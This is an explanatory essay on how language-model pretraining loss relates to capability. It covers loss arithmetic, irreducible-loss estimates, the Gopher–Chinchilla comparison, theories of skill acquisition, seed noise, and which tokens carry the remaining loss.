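# Whether small differences in language-model loss hide large differences in capability

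## What loss measures and what is in dispute

A language model is a program that, given the start of a passage, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous collection of text, repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The result is a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant or an agent through post-training, mainly reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on chosen examples.

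Pretraining reduces a model's loss, which is the average over tokens of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. People value a low loss as a means to capability, meaning success on tasks such as answering exam questions, writing programs that work, or finishing a job that would take a person a day. Researchers disagree about how closely loss and capability are related, and in particular whether a seemingly negligible difference in loss can accompany a large difference in capability. The disagreement began to have practical consequences in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by loss, and published OpenAI's own loss record. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a sharp acceleration in that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration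 in pretraining loss* (2026).

### Loss, nats and perplexity

Suppose a model reads the sentence "She poured the tea", one token per word, and gives the four tokens these probabilities as it reaches them:

| Token | Probability | Minus natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| poured | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| tea | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The last column adds up to 4.605 and averages 1.151. That average is the model's loss on the sentence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so this loss is 1.66 bits per token. A token with probability 1 would add nothing to the sum, and one with a probability close to zero would add a great deal. The product of the four probabilities is 0.01, which is the probability the model gave to the whole sentence, and the sum is minus the natural logarithm of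 that product.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 3.16 here. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. Loss and perplexity can each be calculated from the other, and many papers call the loss "cross-entropy" or "log-perplexity".

The loss is also a rate of compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains this through surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of a token's probability. Surprisal is the smallest number of bits that can encode the token for someone who has the same model. Loss is average surprisal, so a model with a lower loss compresses a text into a smaller file. Greene measured the bits that the open Qwen3 models needed per byte of raw text. The 14-billion-parameter model needed 0.60 bits per byte for news articles from 2026 and 1.87 for *Finnegans Wake*, while gzip, an ordinary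 compression program, needed 3.03 and 3.68. Loss depends on the text as well as the model, so comparing two models' losses makes sense only if both are measured on the same text. Counting bits per byte also allows comparison between models that split the text into different tokens.

### The floor under the loss

No model could reduce the loss on ordinary text to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For the last token of the example, suppose that writers follow "She poured the" with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A predictor that used exactly these frequencies would have an expected loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.611 nats. This is the entropy of the choice, and no predictor can have a lower expected loss. A model that gave each drink a probability of 0.5 would have an expected loss of 0.693 nats. The difference, 0.082 nats, is the KL divergence between the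 true distribution and the model's, which measures the expected extra loss from using the model's distribution instead of the true one. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

The same sum applies to a whole body of text. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) writes the loss as the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence between data and model, calling these the irreducible and reducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* describes the irreducible part as the loss of the best possible predictor, which is equivalent.

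The tea and coffee example supplied the true frequencies, but nobody knows them for real text, because most passages of any length occur only once and their frequencies can't be found by counting. Researchers therefore estimate the floor by training many models of different sizes, fitting a curve to their losses, and working out where the curve would level off if size and data grew without limit. The uncertainty in that extrapolation carries over to every figure for reducible loss. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues were able to estimate the floor for small images, but reported that even the largest language models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate for language.

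Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, supplied one. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constants came out as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss of a model that has only N parameters, however well its developers train it, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a finite supply of text and a finite number of training steps. Both terms shrink slowly. Halving A/N^α takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving B/D^β takes about twelve times as many tokens.

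### Gopher and Chinchilla

The purpose of the formula was to decide how to spend a fixed amount of computation. DeepMind's largest model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had read 300 billion tokens. The fits implied that a smaller model with more text would do better for the same money, so Hoffmann and colleagues built one: Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Put through the formula, with every figure rounded separately, the two models look like this:

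| Model | E | A/N^0.34 | B/D^0.28 | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size adds about 0.03 nats to its loss, and its larger training set subtracts about 0.09. The net reduction is 0.057 nats, under 3% of Gopher's loss, which lowers perplexity from 7.34 to 6.94. The measured gap is similar. On the general web text in the Pile, a public test collection, Gopher's loss was 0.691 bits per byte and Chinchilla's was 0.667, a difference of about 0.07 nats per token, assuming roughly four bytes per token.

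Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test with exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Accuracy also rose from 71.6% to 82.3% on RACE-h, a reading comprehension test, and from 54.4% to 65.1% on average over 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection. But both models scored 81.8% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense, and Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

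Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher cannot show how much capability a 0.057-nat difference in loss accounts for, because the models differ in several other ways. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so it had seen more facts, and some of its advantage on knowledge questions may come directly from that. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser and adjusted the tokenizer, and they warned that the extra training text might have included passages from the language-modelling tests.

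The 0.057 gap is also uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting routine had stopped too early and that rounding β to 0.28 had introduced another error. Their fit has a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. With their constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a gap of 0.026, which is less than half of 0.057. A fit to a different web corpus in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) implies a floor of about 1.87, though the floor should differ between corpora anyway.

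Better fitting routines only partly solve the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed a synthetic set of training runs and found two curves that matched it to within 1% of the best possible fit. When the curves were extrapolated to 300 times the computation of the largest run, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of almost 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts the losses of larger models poorly, and that its predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated.

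Uncertainty about the floor matters more as models approach it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates the floor for its test text at 0.593 bits per byte, against a loss of 0.638 for Kimi-K2-Base, the best reference model under its settings. The gap is about 0.044 bits per byte, or 0.12 nats per token at four bytes per token. The two Chinchilla estimates of the floor, 1.69 and 1.82 nats per token, differ by about as much. So a claim that a model removed a third of the remaining loss deserves suspicion, but a difference between two measured losses on the same text is more reliable, because the floor cancels out of the subtraction.

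### Where the question came from

The idea that a small difference in loss might matter a great deal is older than Chinchilla. After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, the independent writer Gwern Branwen set out his "pretraining thesis" in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). In his account, a model that starts by guessing at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings that down to about 5, learning to spell words brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Each further tenth of a bit takes longer, because the remaining mistakes are rare and often involve something much earlier in the text.

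Branwen's best-known example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't understand gendered pronouns would have to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit of loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so always getting the pronoun right lowers the loss by only 0.014 bits per character, even though the sentence was chosen to contain the difficulty. He estimated that keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, although such mistakes accumulate over a long passage and ruin it. He put human loss at about 0.7 bits per character and that of the models at the time more than 0.4 bits higher. He thought this gap reflected what models lacked in causal reasoning, common sense and understanding of other people's intentions. He wrote that "the last bits are deepest"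 and compared them to the few decisions in a life, among millions of routine ones, that can put a person in jail.

Half of this argument is hard to fault. If understanding pronouns improves prediction, then a perfect predictor of text must handle pronouns as well as anyone who understands them. It is less certain that better prediction means better understanding. A model can also gain 0.014 bits per character by memorising more names, dates and stock phrases, and the average loss would be the same either way. Under the heading "Reasons for doubt", Branwen allowed that a model might keep absorbing surface patterns and facts without ever learning to reason, or that the world might not hold enough text to teach it. He called the thesis logically impeccable but said it had never quite convinced him until GPT-3. In an imagined dialogue, he said he did not know what a further drop in loss would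 bring.

He overstated the fall in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which was about a quarter rather than a half. He compared a loss of about 3.3 for GPT-2 with 1.73 for GPT-3, but the two figures are in different units. The 3.3 is in bits, because he took the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, while the 1.73 comes from a formula that Henighan and colleagues tabulate in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats is 2.3. If anything, the correction helps his case, because the same gain in ability came with a smaller fall in loss.

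That October, Henighan and colleagues reported experimental support from image models. They trained models to predict 32-by-32-pixel images one colour value at a time, then fine-tuned them to name the object in a photograph. The loss on predicting images was already flattening out. By their fitted curve, it is about 2.41 nats per token for a model with ten million parameters and about 2.36 for one with a hundred million, and its floor is 2.20. But the error rate on naming objects kept falling along a smooth curve as the models grew. The researchers inferred that much of the important meaning lies in "the 'last few bits'" near the floor.

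They also offered a more mundane explanation, that pretraining keeps a large model from overfitting the labelled photographs. The models with lower loss were also larger, so their better classification may be due as much to the extra parameters as to the last hundredths of a nat. The result also concerns small images, whose minimum achievable loss is far easier to estimate than that of language.

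### Three claims

Discussions of loss and ability tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim closest to Branwen's is that a small fall in loss accompanies a large gain in ability. Gopher and Chinchilla are one example. Better support would come from a series of models with the same training data and method whose scores climb steeply over a few hundredths of a nat. The claim would be weaker if the climb came from how the test is scored, or if ability rose only in proportion to the loss removed. Whether a gain looks disproportionate depends heavily on how the fall in loss is expressed, because there is no standard conversion between nats and test scores. Chinchilla's loss is 0.057 nats lower than Gopher's, which is under 3% of Gopher's total loss but 19% of its reducible loss by the original constants. Wrong answers on MMLU fell from 40.0% to 32.4%, a relative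 drop of 19% as well, so by this measure the gain was proportionate. The match is partly luck, since the refitted constants give 14%, and results on individual tasks are less regular. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that as loss falls smoothly, accuracy rises steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few.

A separate question is whether two models with equal loss can differ in ability. Loss might determine ability exactly but along a very steep curve, so that small differences in loss would mean large differences in ability, yet models with equal loss would be equally able. Evidence that they can differ would be pairs of models with matching losses on the same text whose task scores differ by more than those of two training runs of the same recipe. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* hypothesizes that averaging over many tokens obscures useful signal, which is a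 reason to expect such pairs. Evidence against would be task scores that fall on a single curve when plotted against loss, whatever the model's size or design. Henighan and colleagues found something like this in part of their work on mathematics, where models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the test problems, including problems harder than any in training. However, those problems were machine-generated exercises with definite answers, and all the models were trained on problems from the same generator.

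Finally, some gains in ability may never show in base-model loss, because developers measure it before post-training starts. The dispute is over how large these gains are, and whether post-training creates ability or draws out what the base model already had. If later training raised a fixed base model's scores a long way, that would be evidence of large gains. Scores that soon reached a ceiling predictable from the base model's loss would be evidence against them. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. It estimates that at a fixed base-model perplexity, the score rises over time about half as fast as it does at the open frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Post-training's share of that rise is less certain, because a newer base model may already have been more capable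 than an older one with the same perplexity.

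## Why an average can conceal a rare ability

Most tokens do not depend on any particular ability. A language model can predict nearly all of a news article without being able to add, because addition matters at only a few tokens. Suppose an ability matters at a fraction f of tokens and lowers the loss at each of them by d nats. If nothing else changes, gaining the ability lowers the average loss by f × d nats.

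Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a rare ability, and gaining it raises the probability of the right token there from 5% to 95%. The loss at such a token falls from 2.996 nats to 0.051. The model goes from failing nearly every time to succeeding nearly every time, yet its average loss falls by only 0.0003 nats. The 0.057-nat gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is large enough to account for almost 200 such abilities, if they affect different tokens. But slightly better predictions at every token could produce the same gap.

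The fraction f depends on both the text and the ability. In a collection of worked sums, one token in ten might depend on addition, and the same improvement would then lower the loss by 0.29 nats.

### Noise between training runs

A number called the seed determines a training run's random starting parameters and the random order of its text, and two runs that differ only in their seeds end with slightly different losses. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens under five seeds. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0027 nats, nine times the gain from the ability above. This deviation was up to three times larger with a higher learning rate or smaller batches. Very little of it came from sampling error in the test text of 838 million tokens, so a longer test would hardly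 have reduced it.

*Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports losses for somewhat larger models. A standard model with 191 million parameters reached 2.6234 nats under one seed and 2.6144 under another. One with 374 million parameters reached 2.4198 and 2.4257. At the smaller size, the paper's new design beat the standard one under two seeds and lost under a third. Its average advantage was 0.0033 nats, which is too small to settle which design is better.

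Seed noise is sometimes smaller than this. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separately sampled pools of text and found standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.0032 nats, depending on the training settings. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 training runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found training highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers. There is little evidence for the largest models because, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out, repeating such runs with new seeds costs too much.

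A researcher who compares two training runs by average loss usually cannot detect a single ability that matters at one token in 10,000. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, an ability worth 2.94 nats has to matter at about one token in 1,100 to change the average by one standard deviation. The researcher could easily find the rare ability by looking only at the tokens that depend on it, where the difference is 2.94 nats.

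### Errors near certainty

Dilution is one reason why large improvements can look small. The logarithm is another, and it applies even at a single token:

| Probability of the right token | Loss (nats) | Gain over the row above | Errors per 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1054 | | 1,000 |
| 99% | 0.0101 | 0.0953 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 0.0090 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 1 |

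Each row has a tenth of the errors of the row above, and each gain is about a tenth of the one before. If a quarter of all tokens improved from 99% to 99.9%, the average loss would fall by 0.0023 nats, which is less than one standard deviation in the OpenEuroLLM experiment. But anyone who needs hundreds of these tokens in a row to be right, as in a computer program, would notice the difference.

Loss can fall a lot while the model's output barely changes. Raising the right token's probability from 0.1% to 1% lowers the loss on that token by 2.3 nats, but the model will still almost never produce it. In a choice between two answers, raising the right one's probability from 49% to 51% lowers the loss by only 0.04 nats, yet it changes the model's preferred answer from wrong to right.

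### Skills learned in order of use

The arithmetic shows that an average could hide a rare ability, but not that language models acquire abilities in this way. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that they do in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. Their theory divides what a model learns into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. In their theory, models learn the most useful quanta first. The theory also assumes that the quanta's frequencies of use follow a power law, in which the k-th most common quantum helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

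Suppose that every prediction uses at most one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss there from b to a. Each new quantum then lowers the average by its frequency times (b − a), which is the dilution formula again. Adding up the quanta that a model has not yet learned gives an average loss of

L(n) ≈ a + C/n^α

where n is the number of quanta learned and C is a constant. This is a smooth curve of the kind that scaling studies find, even though every step along it is an abrupt gain in one skill.

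For Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of about 0.083. At that value, the thousandth quantum matters for about one prediction in 22,000. If learning it lowers the loss on those predictions by 2.94 nats, the average loss falls by 0.00013 nats. After a model had learned the first thousand quanta, more than half of the removable loss would remain, and doubling the number of quanta learned would remove less than 6% of that remainder. If the theory is right, a model could learn many new skills while its average loss barely fell.

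In the theory, a quantum's place in the order depends on how much it reduces loss. The population of an obscure village may be as rare in text as a step in a proof, so the later skills aren't necessarily more valuable. Branwen's claim that the last bits are the deepest also depends on the assumption that rare skills tend to be important.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task designed to fit it. Each input consisted of a label for one of 500 subtasks and a string of 100 bits. The network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, and the three bits were different for each subtask. Some subtasks were far more common than others, following a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, earlier for the more common subtasks, but the average over all subtasks fell smoothly. Rare subtasks took less extra training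 than the theory implied, so the average loss fell slightly faster with training steps than predicted.

The evidence from real language is weaker. On some tokens Pythia's loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these latter tokens depend on several quanta at once. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since both sudden and gradual improvement would fit it. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and they allow that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

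They then tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with an exponent of 1.08, and the measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But the same method gave about 1.1 on the artificial task, where the true exponent was 1.4, so its result is weak evidence for the theory.

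Researchers still build on the theory. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses it to derive how model size and the supply of unique text together limit loss. Other papers dispute its account of how models learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, and proposes a "Domino" model in which, with some common optimisers, the time to reach the n-th skill grows in proportion to n. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent, when some may build on others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from the structure of the data, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel.

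The disagreement over whether models learn skills one by one or in parallel matters most here. If they learn skills one by one, a tiny fall in loss can mean that a model has fully acquired a new ability, whereas if they learn them in parallel, the same fall is more likely to reflect slight improvements in many abilities. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) give some support to one-by-one learning in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They grouped training examples whose losses changed together. Within these groups, they found abrupt improvements that the overall loss curve had smoothed out, in both synthetic arithmetic and English text. Both kinds of learning probably occur, but nobody has measured their proportions in a large model.

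### Combinations of skills

Michaud and colleagues treat skills one at a time, but most real tasks need several at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) try to explain how a small fall in loss could improve a model's command of combinations of skills. They note that training on ten times as much text changes the loss only slightly but changes a model's behaviour a great deal. They argue that this is because most of the loss is irreducible, and the rest comes from the model's misunderstandings.

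A sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd illustrates this: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If a model is asked who feared violence and splits its probability equally between the councilmen and the demonstrators, its loss on that question is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. All of this loss is reducible, because a person is certain that it was the councilmen.

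Arora and Goyal imagine text as short pieces, each of which takes k skills to understand, with the skills drawn at random from a very large set. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood each piece. Its competence at a skill is its success rate on the pieces that need the skill. If its average loss on the questions is δ nats per piece, it can make a serious mistake, meaning a loss of at least half a nat, on at most a fraction 2δ of the pieces.

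Random mixing limits how much those mistakes can concentrate on a few skills, because every piece that needs one skill also needs k − 1 others, and no small set of pieces can contain most of the pieces for a large number of skills. With eight skills to a piece and mistakes on 10% of pieces, the condition guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most about 31%. If mistakes fall to 5% of pieces, that limit falls to about 16%.

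We can extend the argument from single skills to combinations by joining the pieces in pairs and counting a pair as failed if the model makes a mistake in either half. A model that fails on 5% of single pieces fails on at most 10% of pairs. Halving the reducible loss therefore makes the guarantee for pairs of skills as good as the old guarantee for single skills. Arora and Goyal assume that making a model and its training set ten times larger roughly halves the reducible loss. If so, one such increase gives pairs of skills the guarantee that single skills had before, and a second gives it to groups of four.

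In one example, there are 10,000 basic skills, and a model has mastered each one individually after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be about as good at most groups of eight skills as the smaller model is at single skills. There are around 10^32 such groups, so the larger model must handle combinations it never saw in training.

The theory supports the idea of leaps in ability less than it may seem to, because the competence it guarantees improves only roughly in proportion to the fall in reducible loss. By the original Chinchilla constants, loss would have to fall by 0.15 nats to halve Gopher's reducible loss. Chinchilla's improvement of 0.057 nats is far too small to bring pairs of skills up to the old standard. A few hundredths of a nat could do that only in a model already within about a tenth of a nat of the irreducible loss.

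*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) describes a way that ability can grow disproportionately. It treats skills as points in a random network and counts a task as solvable when links connect all the skills it requires. In such networks, a large connected group forms quite suddenly as links are added. With an average of 1.5 links per skill, the largest group holds 58% of the skills, and the chance that it includes all five skills required for a given task is 7%. With an average of three links per skill, the figures are 94% and 74%. Tasks that draw on skills at different levels would improve more smoothly, according to the paper.

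Arora and Goyal's conclusions depend on two assumptions that may not hold. One is that a model's loss on the comprehension questions closely tracks its reducible loss on ordinary text. But some reducible loss must come from things like an author's choice of synonyms, which such questions would not test. Arora and Goyal do prove a weaker link. If a model is ε nats above the floor at some point in a text, there is a two-way question about the next word that it gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). At the 0.12 nats estimated for Kimi-K2-Base, this limit is 49%, about the error rate of a coin toss. The standard form of the inequality used in the proof gives a tighter limit of 24%, but even with that form, a limit of 1% would require a model within 0.0002 nats of the floor.

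The other assumption is that skills mix at random. In real text, organic chemistry skills mostly occur together, so a model's mistakes could be concentrated there without affecting other text. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science or news, but their theory can't predict how fast loss falls within each. Its guarantees also apply to most skills, weighted by how often text uses them, but not to any particular skill, so a rare ability could be an exception even when the average is good. Arora and Goyal also mention that models with the same loss can differ somewhat in performance on language tasks.

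### When loss and correctness disagree

A high loss puts no upper limit on a model's ability. Ivanov imagines a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give the first Z in a test text a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite, but the model could still be arbitrarily capable. He gives this as an extreme case of how a company might make a model's perplexity artificially high. In a milder version, a model gives every token with a Z a probability of one in a million. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z, this adds 0.014 nats to the average loss, more than the differences between seeds described above. Ordinary pretraining would not produce such a model, however, because it most strongly corrects mistakes that have such a high loss.

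Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a result in the other direction, that a model can have a loss close to zero on a text and still get it wrong. They studied copying strings of zeros and ones. In Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, changing one symbol in a long enough input barely alters the output if the network encodes positions in one of the usual ways. Suppose that such a model can confidently copy a string of zeros of any length. If a single zero in a very long string is changed to a one, the model will still write all zeros. It fails to copy the string but gets only one symbol out of N wrong. The loss from that symbol is divided by N, so its contribution to the average shrinks towards zero as the string grows, which is dilution with f = 1/N.

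The researchers tested this on a small Transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits and on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. As the strings grew longer, the probability of correctly copying the final 1 after a row of zeros fell sharply, while the average losses on the two strings converged. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its output too early.

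The theorem is about particular strings that fool a given model. It doesn't show that ordinary text contains many of them, or that a model with a lower average loss on ordinary text is likely to be less capable than one with a higher loss. For that, Veličković and colleagues turned to confidence. Consider three models answering the same yes-or-no questions, each of which always gives its preferred answer the same probability:

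| Model | Correct answers | Probability given to its preferred answer | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.500 |
| B | 85% | 99% | 0.699 |
| C | 90% | 60% | 0.551 |

Model A has the lowest loss but the fewest correct answers. Model B has a higher loss because it is overconfident, and each mistake adds 4.6 nats to its total. At that level of confidence, it would have to answer 89% of questions correctly to match A's loss. Model C is usually right, but its loss is also higher than A's because it is underconfident.

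The rankings by loss and accuracy differ only because B and C give their preferred answers probabilities that don match their actual success rates. If they did match, B's loss would be 0.423 and C's 0.325, and the two rankings would agree. Pretraining pushes models towards accurate probabilities on text like their training text, so the problem should be mild there, but it may not be on unfamiliar material.

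An experiment by Veličković and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a small Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contained an odd or even number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. The experiment shows that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it does, because it used one small network on a task where Transformers are known to generalize poorly to longer strings.

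### At the floor and above it

None of these counterexamples would apply to a predictor that had reached the floor, because its probabilities would match the true ones in every context the text contains. It would write the letter Z as often as people do, and it would be exactly as confident as it should be. Branwen's argument about pronouns also applies to every other ability needed to predict the text. Michaud and colleagues give the example of addition, which has too many possible sums to memorise. A Transformer of the kind that Veličković and colleagues studied could never quite reach the floor on a text that included copied strings of every length.

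Even a model with the lowest possible loss is guaranteed to have only the abilities that predicting the text requires. If the people who wrote the text got a certain kind of sum wrong one time in ten, a perfect predictor would reproduce their mistakes at the same rate.

We can infer much less about a model's abilities when its loss is above the floor. Suppose that lacking an ability adds 3 nats of loss at each token where it matters, because the model gives a probability of 5% to a token that the context makes certain. A model whose average loss is 0.12 nats above the floor could then lack 400 separate abilities that each matter at one token in 10,000, or a single ability that matters at one token in 25. It could also have all of these abilities and be slightly unsure at every token.

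Average loss does rule out some missing abilities. A model can't make up for a missing ability by predicting other tokens better than the best possible predictor, so the loss added by everything it lacks can't exceed its reducible loss, which is how far its loss is above the lowest achievable. If a model's reducible loss is 0.12 nats, it can't lack an ability that lowers loss by 3 nats on one token in ten, because that alone would add 0.3 nats to the average. Lacking an ability that matters on only one token in 10,000 would add 0.0003 nats. To rule that out, an estimate of the lowest achievable loss would have to be that accurate, and the two Chinchilla estimates differ by 0.13 nats.

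## Which tokens carry the remaining loss

Researchers can record a model's loss at every token, sort the tokens into groups and calculate how much each group adds to the average loss. A group's contribution is its share of the tokens multiplied by its own average loss. Researchers have sorted tokens by the size of the loss, the kind of word, how the loss changed during training, and comparison with a better model. It is much harder to tell how much of a group's loss a better model could remove than to find a group with a lot of loss.

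### Tokens with high loss

Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of the Pile. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but these tokens added little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats), depending on the size of the model. The model had given the right token a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000 in these cases.

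A high loss on a token can come from a missing skill or from text that no model could predict. Suppose a news article quotes a passer-by whose surname appears nowhere else, and a thousand surnames are equally likely. Even the best possible predictor would have a loss of 6.9 nats on the surname, so all of that loss is irreducible. A model that can't multiply might have the same loss on the number after "17 × 24 =", and the two tokens would then look the same in a chart of losses by size. A model that can multiply would have almost no loss on the number.

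The spread of losses can also change while the average hardly moves. *SuperBPE* (2025) tests a tokenizer that lets a single token cover several words. An 8-billion-parameter model with this tokenizer had a slightly higher loss per byte than one with ordinary tokens, yet it did better on a wide range of tasks. It had fewer tokens with very high losses and fewer with very low ones. Part of this difference in spread comes from the tokenizer, because easy words such as "the" and "of" less often stand alone as tokens, so the two models' losses aren't measured on the same predictions.

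### Common and rare words

Common words carried most of the loss in the 85-million-parameter models that Chung and Kim (2025) studied in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*. The 2,500 most common words made up about 74% of the training text and accounted for nearly 75% of the total loss on a held-out sample, so their share of the loss roughly matched their share of the text. A model can easily learn a word like "the" and still sometimes have trouble predicting when it will come next. Many of the 2,500 are also ordinary nouns and verbs, and *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) reports substantially higher perplexity on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on text as a whole.

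Chung and Kim made the same measurement on three Pythia models. Multiplying each model's average loss by the approximate share from common words gives this division:

| Pythia model | Average loss (nats) | Share from the 2,500 commonest words | Loss from those words | Loss from all other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 4.32 | 48% | 2.07 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 2.51 | 70% | 1.76 | 0.75 |
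| 6.9 billion | 2.26 | 70% | 1.58 | 0.68 |

Rarer words account for about four-fifths of the fall in loss between the two smaller models. The fall between the two larger models is much smaller, and common words account for most of it. Which words a model gets better at predicting depends on how good it already is, so results from small models may be a poor guide to large ones.

Chung and Kim also trained models that differed only in the size of their vocabulary, the list of tokens they can use. Enlarging the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens lowered the average loss from 3.179 to 3.136 nats. The loss on the common words fell by about 0.1 nats per word, while the loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4 nats. On average, the model with the largest vocabulary gave those rare words about a ninth of the probability that the model with the smallest gave them. Average scores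 on standard tests still improved, probably because the same common words make up 72% to 78% of their text. A test of rare drug names might have ranked the two models in the opposite order.

Numbers and names probably carry some of the reducible loss, though the evidence is indirect. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) examines Mamba, a type of language model that compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory. When the researchers reconstructed the text from that memory, numbers were missing more often than any other part of speech. Among names, organisations were missing most often and places least often. The study measured memory, not loss, but a model that no longer has a number in memory cannot reliably predict it when the text repeats it.

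### Tokens that improve during training

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) trained TinyLlama, a pretrained open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on each of about 320,000 test tokens. They fitted a straight line to each token's losses and classed the loss as falling or rising if the line moved by more than 0.2 between start and finish. They divided the other tokens by whether their final loss was above or below the average.

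| Path of the loss | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Fell | 26% |
| Rose | 12% |
| Stayed high | 11% |

Nearly one token got worse for every two that improved. If each of these tokens had changed by 0.5 nats, the average loss would have fallen by only 0.07 nats. A small change in average loss can thus result from much larger changes in opposite directions on individual tokens. The exact shares depend on the cut-off of 0.2 and on the starting point, since TinyLlama had learned most of the easy tokens before the experiment began.

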